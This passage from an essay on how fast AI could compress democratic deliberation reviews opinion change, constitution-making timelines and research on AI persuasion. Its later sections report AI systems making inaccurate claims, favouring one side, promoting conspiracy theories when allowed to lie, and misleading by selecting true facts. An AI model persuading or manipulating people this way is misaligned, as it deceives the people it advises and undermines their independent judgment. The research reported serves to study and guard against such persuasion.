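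Most issues may be more like the library books. In *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, Hout (2022) found that differences between cohorts were larger than changes within them for 69 percent of 283 survey variables. However, his measure shows whether birth year or survey year better explains differences among respondents, not how much of the change in the average came from replacement. Researchers also disagree about particular issues, such as why support for legal marijuana has grown recently. Kiley and Vaisey attribute the growth mainly to replacement, while Hout (2020), in *A New Compendium of Trends in the General Social Survey, 1972–2018*, attributes it mainly to a shift across all cohorts at once.

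Arguments were probably only part of the reason people changed their minds about same-sex marriage. Rosenfeld emphasises Bill Clinton's support for gay rights in the 1992 presidential campaign and the growing number of Americans who knew they had a gay friend. In a 2013 Pew poll described by The Society Pages, about a third of those who had changed their minds said it was because they knew someone gay. A quarter said they had grown older, become more open or thought about it more.

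### Opinion can turn back

Results published in 2026 make the trend look less secure. In a new Gallup poll, about 65 percent supported same-sex marriage, down from 71 percent in 2022 and 2023. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026) report a continuing decline among Republicans. Generational replacement should have raised support by a point or two in that time. Unless the fall is mostly sampling error, some people stopped supporting same-sex marriage. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V. Increase in bias from 2021-2024* (2026) reports that prejudice rose in those years after falling for more than a decade.

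Young men probably did not cause the reversal. According to the Survey Center on American Life (2026), men in Generation Z are no more conservative on gay rights than men born in the 1980s, and much more liberal than older men. But if new adults only match people in their forties, generational replacement will change opinion more slowly once the older cohorts have died.

Abortion shows why it is risky to predict future opinion from the views of the young. Young Americans strongly favour abortion rights, but Rainey and Jackson (2026), in *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations*, analysed surveys from 1972 to 2022 and found only small differences between generations. Opinion varied more with age and most of all with the year of the survey, and people became steadily more conservative on abortion from about the age of 40. If today's young adults do the same,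 the replacement of older generations will barely change average opinion, although commentators often expect it to increase support.

These effects are hard to separate because any two of age, birth year and survey year determine the third. Someone who is 20 in 2020 was born around 2000, so nobody can compare people who differ in only one of the three. Rainey and Jackson's result depends partly on their statistical model, and Kranjac and Wagmiller's "change within cohorts" mixes the effects of ageing with those of changing times. Still, Rainey and Jackson found large year-to-year shifts in abortion opinion. Kiley and Vaisey's method would have missed these shifts because the whole population moved together.

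### Do scientific fields wait for funerals?

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a similar idea by studying the life sciences after eminent researchers died early. The dead scientists' collaborators published fewer articles, while other researchers in the same fields published 8.6 percent more on average. These extra articles were especially likely to be highly cited, and many came from people new to the field.

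The study measured who published, so it doesn't show that anyone waited for a death before changing their mind. Azoulay and colleagues think that leading scientists hold on to their positions a bit too long, and that intellectual, social and resource barriers keep outsiders away. If they're right, fields could get much of the benefit without waiting for anyone to die, by having leading scientists give up control of grants and journals after a fixed term. The 8.6 percent increase is also too small to suggest that fields make no progress while their leading scientists are alive.

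### Abolition in Britain

British campaigners founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade in 1787. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed the act abolishing slavery in most of the empire in 1833. Most of the people the act freed still had to work for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838, 51 years after the society was founded.

The House of Commons rejected a ban on the slave trade by 163 votes to 88 in 1791 and supported one by 283 to 16 in 1807. Deaths alone could hardly explain so large a swing in 16 years. Members also lost elections and retired, and party leaders and the war with France affected how they voted. By 1833, many people who were adults when the campaign began in 1787 had died, and an electoral reform in 1832 had changed who could vote. No surveys exist that would let us calculate how much each of these changes contributed. But the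 whole campaign fit within one lifetime. William Wilberforce, who led it in Parliament, was 27 when it began and died in 1833, days after learning that the bill to abolish slavery would pass.

The result also depends on the starting date. Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery in 1688, 145 years before the act of 1833. They already argued that people should treat others as they would want to be treated, so an AI that supplied this argument sooner might have made little difference. After 1787, campaigners added mass petitions, a boycott of sugar and the testimony of formerly enslaved people such as Olaudah Equiano. An AI might have helped them organise faster, but it would have helped the planters do so too.

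### What AI could compress

Suppose a constitution needs support to rise from 50 to 60 percent. At 0.4 points a year, generational replacement alone would take 25 years. Advice from AI wouldn't shorten that, because the people whose views have to prevail are still children or not yet born. At the fastest pace in Kranjac and Wagmiller's figures, 1.8 points a year from both processes together, the same rise would take about five and a half years.

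Deliberation can produce larger changes than that. In the Habermas Machine's virtual assembly, support for reducing the prison population rose by 15 points over three weekly sessions. But Kiley and Vaisey's results suggest that many new answers don't last, so organisers should question participants again after a year or two before counting a change as progress. The participants are also a tiny part of the population. Everyone else would have to hear the arguments, and perhaps meet people the decision affects.

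Kiley and Vaisey point out that public attention is limited, so only a few issues at a time can see opinion change as quickly as it did on gay rights. A temporary constitution could be one of those issues. But a settled ranking of uses for the long-term future would raise hundreds of unfamiliar questions, most of which would never get that much attention, so the ranking is much more likely to have to wait for new generations.

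Longer lives would make that wait longer. Suppose adult life lasts 60 years, adults are evenly spread across those ages, and everyone who grows up from now on holds a new belief. The newcomers will be half of all adults after 30 years. If adult life lasted 120 years, this would take 60 years. It would also take 60 years if people stopped dying and the same number of newcomers arrived each year as in the 60-year case, but then the older group would never disappear. If each cohort instead differed only slightly from the one before, a longer-lived population would eventually change at the same speed, but its average opinion would lag further behind that of its youngest members.

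Medicine that kept people physically young might not keep them open to persuasion, since Americans' political identities settle by about 30, long before old age. Software minds could speed up generational replacement enormously, because whoever controlled the hardware could create a million new voters in an afternoon, but this wouldn't improve anyone's reasons for their views.

### Replacement is not deliberation

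Cohort replacement can end a dispute without anyone being persuaded. Suppose 10 percent of a population have three children per couple and pass on all their values, while everyone else has one and a half. The minority doubles relative to the majority in each generation, so after four generations, or about a century, it makes up 64 percent of the population. Values could also drift a little in each generation because of what children see on their screens. Each generation might approve of its own values, although nobody at the start would have endorsed the final ones.

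This is a good reason not to treat the latest generation's opinion as humanity's considered view, but it doesn't justify letting earlier generations stop the change. New people have as much claim to a say as those they replace, and some prejudices may disappear only when the people who hold them die. It helps to check whether older people who live through the same debate change their views in the same direction. They did on same-sex relationships, which suggests that a different upbringing wasn't the only cause. Their views on communist books hardly changed, so that shift may owe more to younger people growing up in a less fearful time than to any argument, though it may still be an improvement.

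The designers of an extrapolation have to decide whether to include generational replacement. Simulating the same people for fifty years, with no births or deaths, would leave out a process that produced more than a third of the change in Americans' views of same-sex relationships. If the designers include births, they also have to decide how the simulated children grow up, and that decision could change the resulting constitution.

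## Find the limits set by institutions

Once enough people have changed their minds, institutions still have to turn the new opinion into rules that also bind those who disagree. A full decision cycle has eight stages. Somebody puts a question on the agenda. Organisers inform the people who will decide and consult those the decision would affect. Drafters write a text, the parties bargain over it, and a parliament or an electorate ratifies it. Officials then apply the rules and review them after a few years. The stages often overlap, and a review can start the cycle again.

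Part of this time goes on work that AI could do faster, such as reading submissions, and part on waiting for the next meeting. But some of it lets people find out what is planned, organise against it or vote out the government responsible. They would lose those chances if the whole process took an afternoon.

### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

At the San Francisco conference that founded the United Nations in 1945, some delegates wanted its Charter to include a bill of rights. As Cançado Trindade recounts in *Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, a committee decided that the conference couldn't write one, "if only for lack of time". The UN gave the job to its new Commission on Human Rights a year later, in June 1946.

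The Commission first met in early 1947 and finished its draft in June 1948. In between, it sent a version to every member government for comment, according to the United Nations' *History of the Declaration*. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, asked leading thinkers around the world how individual rights relate to duties and to the rights of groups. In autumn 1948, a committee of the General Assembly held 81 meetings on the draft in just under ten weeks and considered 168 proposed amendments. The Assembly adopted the declaration on 10 December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions.

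An AI could have compared all 168 proposals with the governments' earlier comments before the first meeting. If that had halved the number of meetings, it would have saved about five weeks of the 30 months that began in June 1946.

The declaration was also quick because it bound nobody. The Commission had planned a binding treaty to go with it but had no time to consider one. The Assembly asked for the treaty on the day it adopted the declaration, split it into two in 1952 and opened both for signature in 1966, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *International Bill of Rights*. Neither treaty became binding until 1976, 27 years after the declaration, because each first needed 35 countries to ratify it, as the Rule of Law Education Centre explains in *International Law*.

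Faster drafting would not have shortened the time between the 1948 declaration and the 1966 treaties by much. OpenGlobalRights' *The International Bill of Human Rights* attributes the 1966 agreement to governments that had begun to see human rights as an answer to problems at home, and no drafter could have given them that motive earlier. Some of the delay was plain obstruction. But UN membership also more than doubled in that time, largely because colonies became independent, so many peoples who had no vote on the declaration could vote on the treaties.

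### Ireland's abortion decision

In 1983, Irish voters approved the Eighth Amendment to the constitution, which prohibited abortion in almost all circumstances. When parliament set up a citizens' assembly in July 2016 to consider the amendment, a referendum on abortion was "barely imaginable", according to Involve's *The Citizens' Assembly Behind The Irish Abortion Referendum* (2018).

The Citizens' Assembly first met to discuss abortion in November 2016. Its 99 randomly chosen members spent five weekends hearing and questioning experts, and finished in April 2017. A parliamentary committee then considered the assembly's recommendations and in December recommended a referendum. The government introduced a bill on 7 March 2018, and both houses had passed it by 28 March, according to the Irish parliament's record, *Bill entitled an Act to amend the Constitution* (Oireachtas, 2018). On 25 May,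 66.4 percent of voters chose repeal. Opponents challenged the result in court, so the president could not sign the amendment until September, after the Supreme Court had dismissed the last appeal (The Irish News, *Eighth Amendment officially removed from the Irish constitution*, 2018). A new law allowed abortion services to begin on 1 January 2019, about 29 months after parliament set up the assembly.

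AI could have shortened some of this. The assembly's ten days of meetings were spread over five months because members had jobs and organisers had to prepare each weekend. An AI could have written much of the briefing material overnight. The review of the law, which had to begin within three years, was even slower. The public consultation opened in December 2021 and received almost 7,000 submissions, according to the Irish Department of Health's *Minister for Health publishes the Review*. It closed in April 2022, but the chair didn't deliver her report until the end of February 2023, as the health minister told the Oireachtas (2023). An AI could read 7,000 submissions in an hour, but it couldn't have reviewed the law in 2019, because hardly anyone had used the new services yet.

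Both sides used the eight weeks between parliament's vote and the referendum to campaign, so that time is harder to call waste. The court challenges changed nothing, but they let the losing side test whether the vote had been lawful. The Council of Europe reports that decision-making was kept slow so that the public and the parties could debate. That explains the slow pace, but it doesn't show that the debate needed all 29 months.

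### The EU AI Act

The European Commission published a White Paper on AI in 2020 and proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 (Pingen (2023), *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*). Member states' governments took until December 2022 to agree on their position, and the European Parliament voted on its position in June 2023. Negotiators for both reached a deal on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Final votes followed in March and May 2024, and the law entered into force that August.

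Companies that make general-purpose AI models have had obligations under the EU AI Act since August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). That was five years and three months after the act was proposed.

The same institutions can move much faster. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a set of changes that, among other things, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It became law in about nine months, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, whereas the original act had taken more than three years. Agreement was easier because the changes didn't alter the core of the law. The EU also had a deadline, since the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026,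 and it published the new text on 24 July. The voting rules were the same both times, so they can't explain why the original took so long. Most of that time was spent bargaining, and AI might have shortened it by finding compromises sooner.

But a quicker law might have been worse. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Negotiations were still going on when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the final act included such rules. If parliament had finished in six months, it would probably have left them out and had to legislate again.

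The year between the obligations and their enforcement also gave companies time to learn the rules before anyone could fine them. They needed that time partly because officials published a code of practice for general-purpose models late, on 10 July 2025 instead of 2 May. AI could help officials write such documents on time and help companies follow them, so better preparation would remove much of the wait before enforcement.

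| Stage | Universal Declaration | Ireland | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 1 year | 2 months, after decades of campaigning | About a year, including consultation and drafting |
| Informing and consulting | During drafting | 5 months | In the same year |
| Drafting | 17 months | 11 months, including the parliamentary committee | In the same year |
| Bargaining | 10 weeks | 3 weeks | 32 months |
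| Ratifying | 2 days; 9 years for the binding treaties | 6 months, including court challenges | 5 months |
| Applying | Binding only through the treaties of 1976 | 3 months | 2 years from entry into force to enforcement |
| Reviewing | A world conference after 20 years | Began after 3 years and took about 17 months | First changes proposed after 15 months |

### National constitutions

A constitution for humanity would resemble national constitutions more than any of these. In *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount (2009) took a random sample of 150 from a database of 806 national constitutions since 1789. They could date the start and end of the process for 148. The process took 16 months on average, a figure raised by a few very slow cases. The median was 10 months, so half of these constitutions were made in that time or less, without any AI.

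These figures usually count time from an official announcement, an election or the drafters' first meeting, so they leave out the years in which people campaigned for a new constitution. They also stop before officials apply the text, and the sample excludes attempts that failed.

Extreme cases show that writing a constitution needs only a small part of the time spent on the whole process. In 1946, American officials in occupied Japan drafted the basic form of a constitution in a little over a week. Elections, parliamentary debate and the emperor's approval brought the total to eight months. In Romania in 1938, a new cabinet took office on 12 February and announced a drafting commission. It published a text on the 21st and held a referendum on the 24th, in which people voted aloud under a state of siege. The king promulgated the constitution on the 27th. Myanmar's military rulers took 17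 years to produce the constitution of 2008. Ginsburg and colleagues suspect that very fast and very slow processes are both more common outside democracies, because the public has no time to mobilise when the process is fast and loses interest when it is slow. This is their impression from cases, and they haven't tested it.

Large consultations generate a lot of reading, which AI would make manageable. Martin (2025) reports that Brazilians sent 72,719 handwritten postcards with suggestions to the assembly that wrote the constitution of 1988. In Cuba in 2018, 78 percent of the population reportedly took part in meetings that produced more than 10,000 proposals. The Cuban case is a reason not to measure legitimacy by the number of comments, because Cubans could send in proposals but couldn't vote the Communist Party out.

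### Which of this time could go

Drafting is the easiest stage to shorten. The political theorist Jon Elster, whose work Ginsburg and colleagues review, recommends an hourglass-shaped process. The public takes part in hearings at the start and ratifies the text at the end. In between, a small group writes and bargains in private, where its members can make concessions without performing for their supporters. If Elster is right, the public loses little when drafting takes a week instead of a year, as long as it can still take part before and after.

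| Stage | What AI could do faster | What people could lose if the stage were very short |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Find problems and gather support | The chance to raise a question that those in power would rather avoid |
| Informing | Explain, translate and answer questions | Notice: many people would hear of the plan too late |
| Consulting | Read and sort submissions | The chance to object while the text can still change |
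| Drafting | Nearly everything | Very little |
| Bargaining | Compare amendments and suggest compromises | Negotiators' chance to check with the people they represent |
| Ratifying | Count votes and prepare court cases | Time for opponents to organise and campaign |
| Applying | Write guidance and train officials | Time to learn the rules before facing penalties |
| Reviewing | Analyse evidence | Experience of the rules, and an election at which to punish those who made them |

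### The argument for a lower bound

The entries in the right-hand column suggest that institutions can't set values for everyone faster than a certain minimum, however good AI becomes. The argument has three premises:

1. Rules legitimately bind people who opposed them only if those people had a fair chance to learn about the rules, organise against them and remove the politicians responsible.
2. Using those chances takes calendar time. People have jobs and families, opponents have to find each other and choose leaders, and elections are often years apart.
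3. Some of the steps have to happen in order. Nobody can campaign against a text that doesn't exist yet, or judge how rules work before officials apply them.

If all three are true, the total can't fall below the time these steps take. Ireland gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the assembly's five months, the two-month campaign and the four months of court challenges all counted towards legitimacy, and the other 18 months were work or waiting, then AI that did everything else ten times faster would have cut the process from 29 months to about 13, and even infinitely fast AI couldn't have cut it below 11.

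The 11 months are open to dispute, because AI would help opponents too. An assistant could tell a farmer within minutes that clause 14 affects her land, and put her in touch with a thousand other farmers by the evening. Assembly members could meet during three weeks' paid leave instead of over five weekends. AI can lower the minimum time but not remove it, which weakens the second premise without refuting it. The farmer would still need time to decide whether to trust the other farmers, and a vote next Tuesday would still exclude anyone who was in hospital or bringing in the harvest.

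Most of the disagreement is about the first premise. One objection is that a fair, open process doesn't reliably make people accept a constitution. Ginsburg and colleagues describe a study by Devra Moehler in Uganda, where the public took an unusually large part in making the constitution. Citizens who participated were no more likely to support the result than those who didn't, although participating did make people more attached to democratic principles and more willing to monitor the government. Thailand's 1997 constitution was also written with wide participation, but few people defended it when a coup ended it in 2006. Germany and Japan have healthy constitutions that foreign powers imposed or elites negotiated.

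Other evidence is more favourable. The University of Texas magazine *Life & Letters* (2023) reports that Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that longer-lived constitutions tended to be easy to amend and to have been drafted in an inclusive, transparent process. The average national constitution survives only 16 years, according to the University of Illinois College of Liberal Arts and Sciences' *Well-Constituted Constitutions* (2007). But countries where people already trust each other may be more willing to open up the drafting process, and their constitutions might have lasted anyway.

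The argument doesn't depend on how this turns out, because people can accept a constitution without having good reason to. A minority who learned of a new constitution the day before the vote could fairly complain even if everyone, including them, then obeyed it for a century.

### Laws that pass in days

Parliaments sometimes complete most of the cycle in less than a week. The British government introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law on 25 March. It gave ministers very wide powers, but few people consider it illegitimate merely because it was quick.

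The act could pass quickly because it came from an institution people already saw as legitimate. Voters had elected the parliament three months earlier under rules almost everyone accepted, and they could vote the government out at the next election. Most of the act also expired after two years, and the House of Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep the act's temporary powers. Opponents had their time to argue after the law took effect instead of before. A founding charter for the whole world couldn't rely on existing legitimacy in this way, because there is no world parliament to pass it.

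Expiry dates can also fail. American legislators introduced the Patriot Act on 23 October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks, and the president signed it three days later. It widened the government's surveillance powers, and 16 of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended the deadline and in March 2006 made 14 of them permanent. By then members had four years of experience with the law and an election had taken place, but the rushed text had become the starting point, and opponents had to argue for taking away powers the government was already using.

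Emergency laws therefore show that rules can take effect long before the minimum time has passed, but not that people can settle anything permanently that quickly.

### Consultation that never closes

Informing, consulting and drafting would happen at the same time if people could comment on a draft continuously. Iceland came close to this in 2011, when a council of 25 citizens drafted a new constitution in about four months, posting drafts online as it went and taking suggestions through social media. In an advisory referendum in October 2012, two thirds of voters wanted the council's text to be the basis of a new constitution.

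Iceland's draft constitution never became law. Under the existing constitution, parliament has to pass an amendment twice, with a general election in between. Parliament didn't hold the first vote before the election of April 2013, and the next government dropped the plan. Online consultation had removed most of the delay from drafting, but the draft still needed approval from people who could reject it.

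Fewer than half of those entitled to vote took part in the referendum, and people who comment online are rarely typical of everyone else. So it isn't clear that the old rules were just an obstacle, even though they let a few dozen politicians block what most voters had asked for. A permanent consultation also favours people with time to spare. Someone who checks the draft once a month may find that others reopened and closed her question while she was at work. To be fair to her, the organisers would have to freeze the text for a while, which brings back the waiting period. The OSCE, a European security organisation that comments on draft constitutional laws, has similarly welcomed compulsory intervals and repeated readings because they balance flexibility against stability.

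### A constitution for the world in a month

The convention MacAskill describes in his Forethought essay on bootstrapping would be much faster than any of the four cases. Once AI developers have built human-level AI that does what people intend, the leading country would invite representatives of every country. They would have one month to write a constitution that settles, for example, who may use the resources of space and what rights AI systems have. If they couldn't settle everything, they could adopt a temporary constitution for one year and then renegotiate.

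The closest precedent is the San Francisco conference, where delegates from 50 countries agreed on the UN Charter in two months, from April to June 1945. It took effect that October. So a month isn't absurd for drafting and bargaining, especially with AI to translate and mediate. But four great powers had published proposals for most of the Charter the previous autumn, so everyone else had half a year to study them. Even then, the delegates had no time for a bill of rights. Time pressure can also break an agreement apart as well as force one, according to Ginsburg and Bisarya, who studied how countries complete constitutions.

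A month leaves no time for the stages before and after the negotiations. Delegates couldn't take a compromise home, hear people's views and come back. Most people in the world would learn what the text said only after their representatives had agreed to it, and nobody would have voted. MacAskill's one-year constitution partly solves this, because people could object during the year. But the rules would already be in force, and many countries wouldn't hold an election in that time.

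One reader of the Forethought essay argued that a month, then a year, then something longer could equally describe a world gradually locking itself in. Whether it does depends on what happens if the year ends without agreement. If the temporary constitution lapses, those who dislike it can wait for it to end, but if it stays in force until a majority replaces it, those who benefit from it have a strong reason to make the talks fail.

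### How short could it be?

We can roughly estimate the minimum time from these cases. A temporary charter is one that expires, can be amended, and allows no irreversible actions in the meantime. For an irreversible charter, Iceland's rule is a sensible model, and Sweden has a similar one, with two votes separated by a general election. The durations below are judgements that assume the drafters publish proposals well before the convention and AI speeds up every stage as much as it can.

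| Step | Temporary charter | Irreversible charter |
|---|---|---|
| A convention drafts and bargains | 1 month | 1 month |
| People study the final text, campaign and vote | 3 months | 3 months |
| Courts hear challenges and governments complete ratification | 2 months | 2 months |
| People live under a temporary version, with an election in every country that holds them | – | 5 years |
| Revision, second campaign, second vote and challenges | – | 6 months |
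| Total | 6 months | 6 years |

The campaign is longer than Ireland's eight weeks because the Irish had been arguing about abortion for 35 years, whereas most people have never thought about who should own an asteroid. Five years is the longest normal term of most elected parliaments, and about as long as Ireland needed to apply and review its abortion law. Early elections everywhere could shorten the wait, but people would then vote on rules they had hardly experienced. In an emergency, the temporary charter could take effect on the day the convention ended, as long as it expired if voters didn't confirm it within the remaining five months.

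These minimums also apply to a computed constitution, except for the month of drafting. An AI that produced a perfect text overnight would still have to publish it, and people would need the same time to oppose it.

This all assumes that rules are legitimate only if people had a real chance to refuse them. Someone who thinks good results are enough to justify a government would drop the waiting periods and keep only the time needed to check that the rules work. Someone who thinks rules are legitimate if people *would* accept them after enough reflection might even replace the vote with a reliable extrapolation of what they would accept. That last theory fits CEV much better than the first, and the choice between them may be the deepest disagreement between supporters of the two routes. Even on the first theory, waiting six years doesn't give people in countries without free elections a real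 chance to refuse.

A stricter theory would rule out the irreversible charter. Thomas Jefferson thought that the dead should not rule the living and that constitutions should therefore expire often. He suggested every 19 years, his estimate of how long a new generation took to become the majority. On his view, a temporary charter could be legitimate after six months, but no waiting period would entitle one generation to bind all later ones.

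## Guard against persuasion when deliberation is compressed

A temporary charter ready in six months would give people only three months to study the text and campaign, and many would learn about it from AI systems. They could hear far more arguments than voters usually do and have less time to find the flaws in them.

AI can make claims much faster than people can check them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. Conversations lasted about 14 minutes, which works out to about one claim every 23 seconds. If each claim took five minutes to check (an invented figure), checking them all would take about three hours. Human opponents also need time to notice a new argument, research a reply and reach the people who heard it.

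The arguments would also come from fewer sources. In a slow public debate, people hear from thousands of journalists, teachers and relatives, whose mistakes partly cancel out. If most people consult the same few AI models, a mistake in one model pushes all its users the same way. If 48 percent of voters support a clause and a widely used model's mistake persuades one opponent in twenty to switch sides, support rises to 50.6 percent and the clause passes.

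A charter might also settle who controls AI systems and what rights those systems have, so the AI advisers or their developers could have a stake in the result. People short of time would probably ask an AI whether the AI's advice was sound. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that people trust a chatbot more when it is more conversational, even if it is wrong.

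### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

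Telling the model about the participant made it less than half a point more persuasive, though many people worry that AI will persuade by working out each person's weak points. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added 1.6 points. Later training mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a version of GPT-4o. The Habermas Machine picks its draft statements in a similar way.

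The most effective instruction was to give people plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Telling stories or appealing to people's moral values worked less well. But the models were less accurate when given this fact-heavy instruction. With the newer GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at first, but that nearly 30 percent of the claims would be inaccurate.

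The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests developers could make an adviser more accurate without making it much less convincing.

Conversation itself may matter less than these results suggest. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

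The 2026 experiments compared AI with skilled people who competed for cash prizes. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of preparation.

| Who tried to persuade | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
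| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The AI lost its entire advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, which cut its claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants also felt they had learned less, so the limits may have reduced useful information as well as pressure.

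Listeners could barely tell when a persuader was misleading them. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation) with listeners' feeling that the other side had lied or made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. An assembly therefore can't rely on its members to notice bad advice by themselves.

### Swaying voters and correcting errors

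*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek et al., 2025) tested persuasion during election campaigns. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters moved just over two points towards Trump. The average shift was about ten points in Canada and Poland, where Scientific American puts the samples at about 1,500 and 2,100 people.

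Facts made the chatbots more persuasive here too. In Canada, a chatbot arguing for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the share of participants who would vote for him by 7.2 points. When the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence, it raised the share by only 2.5 points. The chatbots had instructions to stick to the facts, but those supporting right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries. A constitutional adviser could similarly favour one side even if nobody told it to.

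Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out. Vargiu and Nai add in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) that people outside an experiment hear competing messages and can ignore the chatbot. One conversation could therefore have a smaller effect outside an experiment, but people who depended on an AI for months would have many.

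The same abilities can correct mistakes. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent and had not recovered two months later.

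*Science* later issued an expression of concern about the paper because the researchers had applied their criteria for including participants inconsistently, as Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The drop was still about 20 percent and lasted two months.

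Other experiments support the result. *Just the facts* varied the conversation in eight ways with 1,297 people, and most of the changes made little difference. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that the method works even when people think they are talking to a human, so it doesn't depend on a belief that machines are impartial. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested the method on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election, and those with the strongest beliefs changed their views most. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reported that it also works on conspiracy theories that are still spreading.

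But AI can spread conspiracy theories too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. When the instructions allowed lying, the AI could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Participants rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative, and came away trusting AI more. A later correction reversed the increase in belief. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far less able to promote the theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

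### How long the effects last

| Experiment | What changed | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Views on political issues | 1 month | 36 to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Preference between candidates | Over a month | About a third |
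| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Views on political issues | 5 to 10 months | About 14% |

Lin and colleagues' figure shows how far each person's initial change predicted their change at the follow-up. When they compared the groups directly at the follow-up, the remaining difference in candidate preference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Corrections of conspiracy theories seem to last much longer than changes in political opinion. This may be because people keep hearing the other side of a political argument, while few encounter a new defence of a particular conspiracy theory. If so, changes in political opinion fade partly because people hear rebuttals, which a compressed deliberation would leave out.

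In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. A vote held on the day of the conversation would reflect the full effect, but little of it would remain in a vote ten months later. However, this fading doesn't show that the AI misled anyone, because people also forget good arguments. The effect of human persuaders faded too, from 7.3 points to 0.4.

### Seeing a reason

An adviser helps you see a reason when it points out something relevant to the question and you change your mind because of it. You could then explain the point to somebody else, and you would reconsider if it turned out to be false. If you changed your mind because the adviser flattered you or wore you out, the adviser changed your belief without giving you a reason to change it.

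Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell from their 2026 experiments why making more claims might persuade people. Each claim may add something, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case. If so, the claims could be about almost anything.

An adviser can mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention, so checking the facts doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 40 true facts bear on a clause, 20 for it and 20 against. An adviser that presents only the 20 in favor will pass any fact-check. Observers will notice the omission only if they know some of the facts left out, so the more the AI knows that they don't, the more easily it can mislead people this way.

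Wei Dai, who doubts that humans are safe overseers of powerful AI, described two versions of this danger in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018). In the first, an AI that sincerely tries to help might produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, or put people in situations so new that their values produce almost random judgments. In the second, people use AI to change other people's values for their own benefit. Dai thinks it is easier to train an AI to manipulate people than to protect them, because an AI can learn manipulation by checking whether people end up with the intended values, while training it to protect them requires somebody to specify how manipulation differs from useful discussion.

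Observers can still learn something without understanding every argument. They could randomly assign an adviser to argue for a clause with one group and against it with another. If the adviser shifts both groups' views equally, its success is not evidence for or against the clause. If it has to be accurate and succeeds only when arguing one side, the facts probably favour that side. In similar experiments, Costello and colleagues (2026) found no consistent advantage for the truth when the AI could lie, but a large one when it had to be accurate.

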